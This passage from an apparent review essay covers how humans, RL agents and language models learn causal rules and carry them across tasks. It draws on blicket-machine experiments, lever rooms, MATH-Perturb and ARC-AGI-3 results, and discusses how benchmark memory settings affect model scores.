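A player who brings a CC schema into a CE room at first sees only that the door stays locked. The player may have missed a click, assigned a role to the wrong lever, or brought a schema that doesn't fit. Clicking again can fix a missed click, and trying another lever can fix a wrong role. If the schema is wrong, neither helps for long, and the player has to treat the failure as evidence about the rule.

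Much of the research on this step uses a simpler device, the blicket machine, which Alison Gopnik and David Sobel introduced in 2000 to study how children learn about causes. The machine lights up when someone puts the right objects, called blickets, on it. A blicket looks no different from any other object. Any single blicket lights up the machine under a disjunctive rule, while a conjunctive rule requires two blickets together.

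The order of the objects doesn't matter in these rules, so they are not versions of CC and CE. But the learner again has to find out which objects are blickets and which rule the machine follows. The learner's belief about the rule is an overhypothesis, a term from the philosopher Nelson Goodman (1955). This belief still applies when new objects replace the old ones.

### Two readings of the same evidence

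In 2014, Lucas, Bridgers, Griffiths and Gopnik published an experiment that separates the overhypothesis from knowledge about particular objects. Participants first watched demonstrations with three objects. The table shows them as GX-Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents Mirror Human Causal Reasoning Biases*, later adapted them for language models:

| On the machine | Disjunctive demonstration | Conjunctive demonstration |
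|---|---|---|
| Object 1 | on | off |
| Object 2 | off | off |
| Object 3 | on | off |
| Objects 1 and 2 | on | off |
| Objects 1 and 3 | on | on |
| Objects 2 and 3 | on | off |

The participants then saw the same machine with new objects, A, B and C. A failed alone several times and B failed alone too, but A and C together lit it up. Nobody tried C alone. If one blicket is enough, C is a blicket and A is not. If it takes two, A and C are both blickets. Whether a participant calls A a blicket therefore shows which rule they believe.

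A short calculation shows how the demonstrations can change the answer. Suppose a learner starts with a probability of 0.1 that a machine is conjunctive, gives each object an even chance of being a blicket, and assumes that the machine fails one time in ten when it should light up. The learner then sees two objects, X and Y, fail separately and work together. Under a conjunctive rule, both must be blickets:

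P(evidence | conjunctive) = 1/4 × 0.9 = 0.225

Under a disjunctive rule, a blicket must have failed by chance when it was alone. Adding up the cases in which only X, only Y or both are blickets gives

P(evidence | disjunctive) = 1/4 × (0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 0.047

Each such pair multiplies the odds of a conjunctive rule by about 4.8. The learner's belief in that rule rises from 0.10 to 0.35 after one pair, 0.72 after two and 0.92 after three. A learner who started at 0.5 would reach 0.83 after one pair.

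Leaving B aside, both readings fit the test with A and C almost equally well, so the test barely changes the learner's belief about the rule. The probability that A is a blicket is then about the same as the probability that the rule is conjunctive. It would be 0.10 for a learner without training and 0.92 for one who had seen three conjunctive pairs.

### Children, adults and the choice of tests

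In *Learning the Form of Causal Relationships*, Lucas and Griffiths (2010) ran five experiments to test a hierarchical Bayesian model from the same family as the lever-room learner. The experiments covered both rules, machines that sometimes fail, and how learning in one domain affects judgements in another. The model predicted people's judgements accurately and did better than several alternatives.

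Lucas, Gopnik and Griffiths, in *Developmental differences in learning the forms of causal relationships*, found that children can learn an overhypothesis from a handful of events. In the 2014 experiment, preschool children readily inferred a conjunctive rule after conjunctive demonstrations, while adults tended to stay with a disjunctive one. A later study found the same tendency in adults from different cultures and social backgrounds. A common explanation is that children have weaker prior commitments, so in the example above they would start nearer to 0.5 than to 0.1.

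Adults are much better at working out a rule when they can choose their own tests. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026) gave 102 adults four objects and let them test any combination for as long as they liked. Another 102 each watched a matched participant's tests, so they saw the same evidence but didn't choose it. Under the conjunctive rule, 69% of the active group named exactly the right objects, compared with 45% of the observers. The rule itself was identified by 82% of the active group and 69% of the observers, where guessing would give 50%.

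A third group proposed tests but saw the results of someone else's tests. Only 12% of this group found the right objects under the conjunctive rule. Samiei and colleagues conclude that people need to see the results of the tests they choose. The low score may also reflect confusion, since the results often had nothing to do with the tests participants had just proposed.

Knowing which rules are possible also changes how children explore. In *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022), some children saw one machine of each kind before they explored a new one. When the new machine was disjunctive, these children made 15.4 tests on average and tried 5.4 of the seven possible combinations. Children whose demonstrations had left the rules unclear made 8.95 tests and tried 3.7 combinations, although they spent almost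 as long exploring.

### Learning agents and language models

The same research group (Kosoy, Chan and colleagues, 2022) then gave the task to artificial agents in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*. They trained A2C and a version of PPO on machines with three objects. The agents could explore before they had to classify each object as a blicket or not. They earned a point for each blicket they identified and lost a point for each mistake.

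Agents with a recurrent memory learned the training machines best. But when the researchers left one of the rules, or some of the machines that followed it, out of training, no agent did well on the omitted rule or machines. Agents trained on both rules could soon tell which rule a machine followed, but they couldn't work out which objects were blickets.

Kosoy and colleagues concluded that the agents had mostly memorised the machines, but warned that there may have been too few machines to learn from. Three objects allow only three pairs of blickets, so the two rules produce six machines. A simple lookup table with a record of past observations mastered them in 70 episodes on average.

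Training text biases how language models approach the task. GX-Chen and colleagues gave GPT-4o, DeepSeek-R1 and several other models a text version in which they could put objects on the machine and take them off. The models reliably found disjunctive rules but struggled with conjunctive ones, even when the evidence for both was equally strong. The bias appeared across model families, sizes and prompts, and performance fell as the number of objects grew. In the ambiguous test with A and C, the models' answers resembled those of adults more than those of children.

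GX-Chen and colleagues reduced the bias without retraining the models. They had a model propose many explanations, removed the duplicates and gave the rest equal weight. The model then chose tests that would eliminate as many as possible. With eight objects and enough starting explanations, it did as well on conjunctive machines as on disjunctive ones. In the earlier calculation, this would be like moving the starting belief from 0.1 towards 0.5. But the method can only give weight to explanations that the model proposes, so if none of them is "the rule changed halfway through", testing cannot lead the model to it.

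The 2026 experiment by Samiei and colleagues included newer models. These are the shares of trials in which people and models found both the rule and the exact blickets:

| | Conjunctive | Disjunctive |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 67% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 92% | 100% |
| GPT-5 mini | 63% | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 42% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 33% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 25% | 75% |
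| DeepSeek Chat | 4% | 46% |

Each model's 24 trials per rule covered only six different machines, each used four times. The bias had almost disappeared in GPT-5, which did better than the average adult on both rules. Samiei and colleagues write that models still lag behind the best human explorers on conjunctive rules. However, they define the best explorers as people who got everything right, so no model could have beaten them.

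### A rule that changes midway

In all these experiments, each machine's rule stays the same. Psychologists have long studied what happens when a rule changes without warning. In the Wisconsin Card Sorting Test of 1948, for instance, people have to notice that the rule they have been using to sort cards no longer works.

Whether a learner notices that a rule has changed depends partly on what it tests. Suppose a machine used to need objects A and B together to light up, and now either is enough. A learner who keeps testing A and B together will never see the change, because the machine still lights up. Only a test that should fail under the old rule, such as A alone, can reveal it. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this kind of confirmation bias in language models. In its version of the blicket task, a model alternates between guessing the rule and testing objects for 45 turns, and the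 paper measures the ratio of tests that don't fit the model's current guess to tests that do.

In *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning*, Alderete and colleagues changed the rule within a trial. The machine had five objects and at first needed two of them, say A and B, to light up. In most of the 1,085 trials, the rule changed without notice after a set number of successes. The machine then needed only C in the easier version, and C, D and E together in the harder one.

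The researchers compared three agents, all built on Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5:

- The **plain agent** received only a description of the task, including the conjunctive and disjunctive rules.
- The **stepwise agent** also had an explicit sequence of steps: test single objects, test combinations, evaluate the hypotheses, and verify the answer. It could go back to an earlier step.
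- The **monitored agent** had the same steps and a second, smaller model watching its progress. The smaller model scored from 0 to 10 how clearly a rule that had worked consistently had stopped working. At 6 or above, the program told the agent that the rule appeared to have changed and added a new step for investigating the change.

Each agent played the harder version 50 times, with up to 75 actions per trial:

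| Outcome | Plain | Stepwise | Monitored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answered before the change (counted as right) | 13 | 3 | 4 |
| Rule changed, machine never lit up again | 7 | 14 | 3 |
| Machine lit up again, right answer | 22 | 31 | 41 |
| Machine lit up again, wrong answer | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| All right answers | 35 | 34 | 45 |

Once an agent had lit up the machine under the new rule, the steps helped it find the exact rule. The plain agent was right in 73% of these trials and the stepwise agent in 94% (p = 0.038). In all eight of its mistakes, the plain agent named all five objects as blickets. Adding the monitor barely changed accuracy in these trials, but it cut from 14 to 3 the number of trials in which the machine never lit up again (p = 0.003).

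Alderete and colleagues describe the second-row trials as a trap in which the agent answered before seeing any sign of the change. All of these answers named A and B. But the researchers sorted trials by how often the machine lit up, so the same row would also include any trial in which an agent saw A and B fail and still gave the old answer. The monitor should react only after a failure, so it couldn't have helped an agent that had seen none. If the monitor caused the drop from 14 to 3, some of the stepwise agents probably saw the old rule fail and ignored it. The monitor's benefit would then be more relevant to incongruent transfer than it is in the researchers' account.

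In the easier version, the monitor's advantage over the plain agent nearly disappeared. When the rule changed after three successes, the plain agent was right in 87% of 110 trials, the stepwise agent in 77% and the monitored agent in 89%. The monitored agent's reported advantage (p = 0.015, one-tailed) is over the stepwise agent. Once the machine had lit up again, all three agents were right at least 97% of the time.

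The overall score also rewards stopping early. When the rule was set to change after five successes, the plain agent answered before the change in 47 of 50 trials and scored 100%. The monitored agent explored more, encountered the change more often and scored 84%.

### Where the monitor didn't help

Alderete and colleagues also tested two machines whose rules stayed the same but depended on something the task description didn't mention. One needed A and B in a particular order. The plain agent solved it in 20% of trials and the monitored agent in 30%, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.276). Order also separates CC from CE in the lever rooms.

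The other machine responded to the right pair only 70% of the time. The plain and stepwise agents each solved it in 77% of trials, and the monitored agent in 73%. The monitor detected the randomness in 77% of trials, but the agent still couldn't reliably tell a blicket that had failed by chance from an object that never worked.

Random failures also make a real change harder to detect. Suppose a pair of objects has always worked, and a learner thinks there is a 1% chance that the rule has just changed so that the pair no longer works. If the machine never fails by chance, one failure proves the change. If it fails by chance 10% of the time, the learner needs three failures in a row to become more than 90% sure. At 30%, the failure rate in this experiment, the learner needs six.

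A more basic objection is that people specified in advance what the monitor should detect. The researchers wrote four triggers, for a changed rule, an effect of order, random failures and a machine that never lights up. When the trigger for a changed rule fired, the new step included an instruction to test the objects again, singly and in combination. The agent was therefore given the overhypothesis it needed, much as the Bayesian lever-room learner was given its list of schemas. Alderete and colleagues acknowledge that people wrote the monitors, and propose testing whether an agent with memory can learn from earlier trials to expect changes.

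A useful control would be a neutral message, such as "Check your answer again before you submit it", sent at the same moment. If this message helped just as much, the benefit would come from making the agent continue rather than from telling it that the rule had changed.

All four authors work for Amigo AI, a company that builds agents of this kind. They refined the agents and the task over many rounds, and adopted their main measure after seeing early results. But they repeated the main comparisons in separate batches and reported the failures on order and randomness, which further rounds of changes did not fix.

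### Familiar mathematics problems that need a new method

A mathematics problem can also look familiar when the usual method no longer works. In *MATH-Perturb*, Huang, Guo and colleagues (2025) took 279 of the hardest problems from MATH, a collection of American school competition problems, and made two altered versions of each. Both versions differ from the original by only a few words or numbers. The simple version has a different answer but needs the same method, while the hard version can't be solved by that method.

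One original problem asks for the probability that three people chosen at random from a round table of ten were sitting next to each other. There are 120 possible groups and 10 sets of neighbours, so the answer is 1/12. In the hard version, the three people speak in a particular order, and each speaker must sit next to the one before. The three must still be neighbours, but the person in the middle must speak second, which happens in a third of the possible orders, so the answer is 1/36. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got this wrong in half of 20 attempts, and in 30% of those mistakes it treated it as the original problem.

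The researchers tested 18 models without tools. These are the scores of five:

| Model | Original | Same method works | Old method fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 94.3% | 95.0% | 78.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 92.5% | 91.0% | 78.1% |
| o1-preview | 87.8% | 87.8% | 72.4% |
| GPT-4o | 67.0% | 62.0% | 39.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 64.5% | 58.4% | 38.7% |

The simple versions resemble new-layout transfer, and the hard ones resemble incongruent transfer. But the hard versions also require more advanced mathematics, so the drop in the last column doesn't measure how often models applied the wrong method. To estimate that, Huang and colleagues read 20 wrong answers from each of two models, all to problems that the model could solve in an easier version. They attributed 40% of o1-mini's errors and 25% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's to memorised methods or assumptions. For o1-mini, this is about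 8% of all the hard problems. With only 20 answers, the true share of o1-mini's errors could be anywhere from about 20% to 65%.

A second experiment controls for difficulty by giving a model the same altered problem with and without the original problem and its solution. The worked example helped nearly all the models on the simple versions. On the hard versions, it corrected 24% to 40% of the large commercial models' errors but also caused errors on problems they had solved without it. An example can supply useful mathematics but also lead a model to use the wrong method. For most models, the overall gain was less than five percentage points.

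In *MATH-Perturb*, even o1-mini, a model from 2024, solved more than three quarters of the problems on which the old method fails. *Numerical Sensitivity and Robustness* (2025) cites many studies as showing that language models solve mathematics problems only by complex pattern matching, but the *MATH-Perturb* results don't support such a strong claim.

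## Language models in lever rooms and in games that add new mechanics

In a lever room, a language model has to find out how the lock works by acting on it, whereas a mathematics problem states everything the solver needs. Xiang and colleagues tested four models in lever rooms: OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and DeepSeek-V3.2. They concluded that models, unlike people, can't use what they know about a structure until they have found a first solution in the new room. But knowing the structure only starts to help at that point, so a learner with a good schema could produce the same pattern.

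### Clearing a single room

Xiang and colleagues ran about 30 copies of each model in a CC4 room and another 30 in a CE4 room, with the usual limit of 30 attempts. In the text version, the prompt included every lever's position, colour and state, an instruction to find all the solutions, the model's earlier actions with their results, and the number of solutions that remained. The image version showed the room and the effects of the model's actions only in pictures. A third version supplied both text and images. The researchers tested DeepSeek only on the text version.

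These are the results for text, next to those of people in their first room:

| | Cleared CC4 | Cleared CE4 | Attempts in CC4 | Attempts in CE4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 65% | 65% | 19.4 | 22.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 100% | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 67% | 11.8 | 19.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 68% | 87% | 16.9 | 14.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 97% | 86% | 18.6 | 20.1 |

Gemini, GPT-5.2 and Claude needed significantly fewer attempts than people, and DeepSeek needed about as many. The written record may explain much of the difference. Trying pairs of active levers at random takes 9.75 attempts on average with a record of past pairs and 22 without one. Gemini averaged 9.08 over both structures and people averaged 20.66. But a record isn't enough to match Gemini's result, because GPT-5.2 and Claude had the same kind of record and averaged almost 16.

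Gemini's attempts can be split further. Every copy cleared its room, and Xiang and colleagues give 4.75 attempts for the first solution and 3.30 for the second. That leaves about one attempt for the third:

| | First solution | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 4.75 | 3.30 | about 1 |
| Methodical search that ignores structure | 3.25 | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| Ideal player with the right schema | about 2 | 1 | 1 |

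Gemini was no faster than a blind search at finding its second solution, but it found the third almost immediately. Two solutions are enough to show which lever they share and whether it comes first or second, so Gemini had probably worked out the structure by then. In people and in Claude, the number of attempts dropped suddenly after the first solution (from 7.19 to 2.62). Xiang and colleagues describe Gemini's improvement as gradual by contrast, but its attempts also seem to have dropped suddenly, after the second solution.

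They also report that all the models found one structure easier than the other, and suggest that the models had learned a preference for one direction of causal reasoning from their training text. GPT-5.2 and Gemini did significantly better in CC4. Claude cleared more CE4 rooms, but the difference in its number of attempts was not statistically significant (p = 0.35). Gemini's result could also arise without such a preference. A learner that knows nothing about structure, and only learns not to start with levers that don't move, needs about two and a half fewer attempts in CC4 than in CE4, compared with about two fewer for Gemini.

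Pictures mostly made the task harder. These are the average attempts over both structures:

| | Text | Text and images | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.8 | 24.1 | 27.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.7 | 14.1 | 21.4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.1 | 10.4 | about 11 |

Xiang and colleagues conclude that the models reason mainly with text and that images distract them. Claude is an exception, since it cleared more rooms of both kinds when images were added to the text. Only Gemini was clearly better than people on the image version, which is the closest to what people did because they played the game on a screen. GPT-5.2 cleared 39% of the CC4 rooms and 10% of the CE4 rooms from images alone. The lock works the same way in every version, so a model that succeeds with text but fails with images probably has trouble seeing what its pushes did.

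### Three solutions from an earlier room

In their second experiment, Xiang and colleagues added the solutions of an earlier room to the text prompt. Each solution was a plain instruction, such as pushing the lower-left lever, then the upper-left lever, and then trying the door. The earlier room had the same structure as the new one but a different layout, and its colours could differ too. They again tested 30 copies of each model on each structure.

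| | Attempts without earlier room | Attempts with it | Change | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 20.66 | 13.85 | −33.0% | < 0.001 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 9.08 | 7.33 | −19.3% | 0.003 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 15.74 | 12.92 | −17.9% | 0.090 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 19.35 | 17.32 | −10.5% | 0.089 |
| GPT-5.2 | 15.77 | 17.43 | +10.5% | 0.266 |

Only Gemini's improvement was statistically significant. Claude's was almost as large in proportion, but its copies varied far more from one another. The 95% confidence interval for Claude runs from about half an attempt lost to about six saved, nearly as many as people saved, so the result doesn't show that Claude carried nothing over. For GPT-5.2, the interval runs from almost five attempts lost to just over one saved, so a large benefit is unlikely.

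Gemini also had less room to improve. An ideal player needs about four attempts, so Gemini could have cut about five attempts at most, and people nearly 17. Gemini achieved about a third of its possible reduction, and people about two fifths of theirs.

Including the earlier solutions in the prompt had its clearest effect on the second solution. Gemini found it in 1.13 attempts instead of 3.30 (p < 0.001), and DeepSeek in 5.57 instead of 7.52 (p = 0.016). GPT-5.2 and Claude did not improve significantly. None of the four models found its first solution significantly faster.

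### Does transfer begin only after a first success?

People did find their first solution faster after training, in about five attempts instead of nine. Xiang and colleagues consider this the crucial difference between people and models. In their view, people have a portable schema that guides them from the first push, while a model doesn't use its knowledge until it has matched the abstract structure to the levers in front of it. They call this matching "environmental grounding" and describe the need for it as a fundamental limitation of current models.

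But every learner has to do this matching, because nothing at the start of a new room shows which of the active levers goes first. Even an ideal player benefits from a schema only after the first solution, which is where Gemini and DeepSeek improved.

People probably found the first solution more efficiently because they had practised with the levers in six rooms, while the models had read three sentences about one room. In Xiang and colleagues' example, those sentences identify the levers by position, which is useless in a new layout, and don't mention colour. A model can learn from them that levers need a push, but it learns much less about how to search than a person does in six rooms.

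Gemini hardly needed the practice. Without any help, it found its first solution in 4.75 attempts, slightly fewer than people took after training. Finding a first solution quickly therefore doesn't show that a solver has a portable schema.

The comparison is also hard to interpret because the two kinds of training differ in other ways. People went from three levers to four, which is congruent transfer. The models were given three solutions, so their earlier room must also have had four active levers, and only the layout changed. People discovered the structure themselves over several rooms, while the models had one example. Gick and Holyoak's readers usually needed two stories to form a schema. A fair test would give people the same three sentences, or let the models play six rooms and keep their records.

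#### What Gemini may have learned from the example

Gemini's average of 1.13 attempts is lower than several weaker kinds of knowledge would have produced. For example, if it had learned only that solutions share a lever, but not which one, then after finding that A then B works, it would have to choose whether to keep A or B, and would need 1.5 attempts on average. With 60 copies of the model, 1.13 is clearly below that.

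Gemini might have taken the order from the example or worked out the order in the new room. It usually failed a few times before its first success, and a single failed attempt reveals the structure two times out of three. But without the example, Gemini had the same evidence and didn't use it. Perhaps reading three solutions that share a lever prompted it to look for a shared lever in its own record.

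An incongruent group would separate these possibilities, and the experiment had none. Some copies of the model would read the solutions of a CE4 room and then enter a CC4 room, or the reverse. The expected number of attempts for the second solution would be:

| What the model takes from the example | Same structure | Other structure |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 3.25 | 3.25 |
| "Solutions share a lever" | 1.5 | 1.5 |
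| A prompt to look for the pattern in its own failures | just over 1 | just over 1 |
| The schema, which it revises if wrong | 1 | 2 |
| The schema, which it never revises | 1 | never found |

The first, second and last two rows assume that the model does not use its earlier failures. In practice a model may mix these strategies, but a rise from about one attempt to two would be good evidence that Gemini had learned the order of the roles from the text.

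Besides their conclusion about the first solution, Xiang and colleagues also write that the gap between people and models is not a matter of scale or data. Their experiment can't show this, because it compares four models from four companies without varying the size or training of any of them. They allow that ordinary learning from examples in the prompt might explain part of the delay.

### Games whose levels build on one another

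Successors to all four of those models have since played games much stranger than a lever room. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a set of 135 small games for testing how well an agent learns an unfamiliar environment. The player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, it can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. There are no instructions, so the player has to discover what the controls do and what counts as winning.

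Each game is a series of levels. The first is an easy tutorial on the basic way of interacting, which players sometimes win by luck. In one game, random play succeeds once in 355 tries. Later levels combine ideas from earlier ones. The designers had to give each game several *mechanics* (rules about how its objects behave or respond) and avoid games that only repeat one mechanic on a larger scale.

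A later level therefore resembles congruent transfer, because it keeps the old rules and adds a new mechanic. That mechanic can be harder to learn than the fourth lever in CC4, though. The fourth lever does the same job as two levers the player already knows, while a new mechanic may play a role that didn't exist before.

The designers tried to prevent transfer from one game to another. They considered two games too similar if a single program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate programs combined. Most of what a player can usefully carry forward therefore comes from earlier levels of the same game.

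#### How the scoring works

The score compares the number of actions an agent takes, *a*, with a human baseline, *h*. The baseline is roughly the median among the people who completed the level on their first encounter with the game:

level score = [min(1.15, *h*/*a*)]²

An agent that needs twice as many actions as people gets 25% for the level, and one that needs ten times as many gets 1%. The limit of 1.15 keeps one lucky shortcut from dominating the result. Each level is weighted by its position in the game, so in a game with five levels the first contributes 1/15 of the score and the fifth 5/15. An agent can't score more for a game than the weighted share of levels it has completed. The official tests stop an agent that has used five times the human median number of actions on a level.

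Agents can reach the same score in different ways. An agent that plays the first three of five levels as well as people and then gets stuck scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. An agent that completes all five levels but always takes about 1.6 times as many actions as people also scores about 40%. The first agent may have failed to learn a new mechanic, while the second handled all of them.

ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026) gives the human score as 100%, meaning that some people can solve each game. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept it if at least two of them finished it. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester scored only 48% on the 25 public games.

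When the games came out in March 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest among models, with 0.50% on the 55 "semi-private" games that the foundation uses to test commercial models. An agent would get about the same score if it completed the first level of one in every 13 games as efficiently as people do, and nothing else. At this stage the models mostly hadn't learned enough to pass the tutorial, so their low scores didn't come from failing to extend what they had learned.

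### Wrong rules that survived the first level

Two slightly later models, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, sometimes got past it but made mistakes on the next level. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* examines 160 replays of the two models on the public games, together with their written reasoning. Coding agents compared each replay with a correct strategy, and a person checked their findings. On the semi-private games, GPT-5.5 had scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 0.18%.

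In a game called ka59, Opus 4.7 cleared the first level in 37 actions using a mistaken theory that clicking teleported its character. The first level was easy enough to clear despite this error. The second required the player to match shapes and push objects, but Opus 4.7 kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them and never recovered.

The game's rule was the same in both levels, but nothing in the first level contradicted the model's theory, just as one solution in a three-lever room fits both CC and CE. The second level must have looked to the model like an incongruent room, where a plan that had just succeeded no longer worked. The model behaved much like a learner that never revises its schema.

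In the other example, ar25, Opus 4.7 correctly noticed by its fourth action that movements were mirrored, and it cleared the first level. The second level added a mirror line that the player could move. Opus 4.7 discovered this at action 227, but then turned to rules it had made up about punching holes and needing to flip something. ARC Prize treats both games as cases where early success hid a missing or distorted idea. That description fits ka59 better than ar25, where the model had understood the first level and found the new mechanic but had trouble combining the two.

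GPT-5.5 tended to have the opposite problem. In ar25 it also identified the mirror effect, but it kept considering whether the game was Tetris, Frogger or Pong and never settled on a plan. Both models often borrowed rules from well-known games that looked similar. In one game, GPT-5.5 treated the task as Breakout when it should have been combining keys. This is negative transfer from training data rather than from an earlier level. It makes a wrong theory on level two hard to trace, because the model may have learned it on level one or carried it over from training.

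ARC Prize concludes that the models solved a level without learning the game. The replays also can't rule out that a model learned something and then lost it. According to OpenAI, the official test program kept only the most recent 175,000 characters of a game. Each picture has 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell the model could see at most about 42 pictures. If Opus 4.7 played ar25 under this limit, the pictures from the first level had dropped out long before action 227.

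### From under 1% to nearly 100%

OpenAI looked into this limit in July 2026, when its GPT-5.6 Sol scored only 7.8% on the semi-private games. Besides dropping old moves, the test program discarded the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could still see its recent moves and some brief notes, but not the reasoning behind them, so it had to work out the game again at each turn. OpenAI changed the settings to keep the private reasoning and to replace the dropping of old messages with "compaction", which summarises the model's history when it grows too long. With both changes, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. OpenAI gives no separate score for either change.

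The foundation now reports two kinds of results. In its **Standard** set-up, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The **Provider Adapter** set-up preserves the model's reasoning state between actions and compacts long histories. The difference between them is large:

| Model | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (October) | 49.8% | 97.5% |
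| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The figures for GPT-6 Astra come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The other Standard scores come from Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, and the rest of the right-hand column matches ARC Prize's *Results*. *Results* doesn't list the set-up for Fable 5.2, but the score almost certainly comes from the adapter because it is so far above the Standard one.

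Better memory accounts for only part of the progress. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Claude Opus 5 had already reached 30.2% in the summer. Standard scores have kept rising since. With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many per level on average.

The ability is far from universal among current models. ARC Prize lists Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small at 2.55% and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 5.81%. These models scored 81.7% and 78.1% on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier test in which the solver infers a rule from a few finished examples. So a model can be good at finding a rule in evidence it is given and still do badly when it has to produce the evidence itself. Xiang and colleagues' transfer experiment required both skills, because the models read the old room's solutions but had to explore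 the new room.

### What a model has to carry from one move to the next

GPT-6 Astra has the same weights and plays the same games in both set-ups, so the difference between its 62.7% in the Standard set-up and 99.9% in the other must come from the information it receives at the next move. A low score in the Standard set-up therefore doesn't show that the model couldn't discover the rules, because it may have discovered them and written a poor note.

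ARC Prize also varied how much the model was allowed to reason before each move:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the adapter, the amount of reasoning hardly mattered. In the Standard set-up it mattered a great deal, presumably because a model that has lost its earlier thinking needs to reconstruct it. (Why no reasoning worked better than a little is unclear.)

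The bottom row is the most surprising. If the model does no private reasoning at this setting, the adapter had no reasoning to preserve, yet it still raised the model's score by more than 60 points. Most of that gain would then have to come from the fuller history of what the model had seen and done. The winning paper in the foundation's 2026 competition is consistent with this explanation. Faisal reports that Alexis Fox and co-authors gave a model a complete record of its observations and actions and let it search the record with code.

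The notes help explain what gets lost. GPT-6 Astra invented a compact shorthand for each game. In one it recorded the lengths of several mechanisms, the order in which to extend and shorten them, and the coordinates of the button for each operation. In another it recorded the turn, its position, which way it was facing and that it was carrying nothing. Notes like these are excellent for finishing the current level, but coordinates are surface details that may change on the next one, where the player needs the general rule. Good notes have to record both the schema and how it maps onto the current objects, and the model has to tell the two apart before it knows what the next level will look like.

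A model can keep rules by writing them as a program. ARC Prize also ran GPT-6 Astra in PRO-LONG, a set-up that let it write and run code. In a maze game with guards, the model first wrote a program for finding its way, then one with rules for combat, one that predicted how patrols move, and one that checked its predictions against what happened. Writing a separate piece of code for each mechanic is close to how extending a schema should look. However, this evidence comes from one game, and the account doesn't cover how much of the older code the model reused unchanged.

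Zeng, Wang and colleagues, in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, built a system that requires a model to write the game's rules as a program, test the program against the moves so far and plan inside it. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% on the public games this way, compared with 13.3% in the official set-up and 38.3% with OpenAI's two settings, all with the same weights. The 95.35% is somewhat inflated, because the researchers replayed any game with a score below 80 at a higher reasoning setting and kept the better result.

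#### Which set-up is the fair one?

Whether a test should preserve a model's reasoning depends on what the test is meant to measure. ARC Prize argues that a generally intelligent system should be able to decide for itself what to write down, and that a common set-up makes different companies' models comparable. OpenAI replies that it trains its models to keep their reasoning, so a test that discards the reasoning measures them under conditions that never occur in use. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that François Chollet, who co-founded ARC Prize, accepts general settings that are open to every customer but not software built for the benchmark.

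Some evidence supports the objection to purpose-built software. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a system that raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% in a variant of one public game and left it at 0% in another. The system's designers had worked with a few of the public games, and what they built into it didn't carry over to all the others. In such a case, the designers are responsible for some of the transfer, or the failure to transfer.

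The adapter is a better guide than the Standard set-up to what an agent has learned. People in the lever rooms kept their memories from one room to the next, and making them forget each push would have been a poor way to test their grasp of CC. The Standard set-up tests whether an agent can put what it has learned into a form it can use later without the experience it learned from, which is also worth knowing.

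### Why the games do not isolate transfer

A score near 100% shows that a model can cope with new mechanics as they arrive, but not how much the earlier levels helped. Unlike the lever-room experiments, ARC-AGI-3 has no baseline group, which here would be players who start at level four. A model that plays level four well may be using what it learned on the first three, or it may be quick enough to have worked out the whole level from scratch.

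The human baseline can't replace this group, because the people in it had also played the earlier levels. Each level's baseline also counts only the people who completed that level, so on the last level of a hard game, *h* may come from two or three of the ten people who tried.

Comparing the number of actions an agent takes on successive levels, as one does with attempts in successive lever rooms, doesn't help either, because later levels are longer. In one game, people take fewer than five actions on the first level and about 50 on the sixth, so even an agent that has learned a great deal will need more actions at the end. A better measure would be the number of actions beyond the shortest solution, whose length *ARC-AGI-3* estimates for someone who already understands the game. If the shortest solution takes 40 actions and an agent uses 45, it spent at most five on exploring. But even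 such a small number could reflect either good transfer or fast learning.

The adapter preserves information after every action, including those within a level, so some of the 37 points that GPT-6 Astra gained from it must reflect better play inside single levels. The totals don't show how many points came from knowledge carried from one level to the next.

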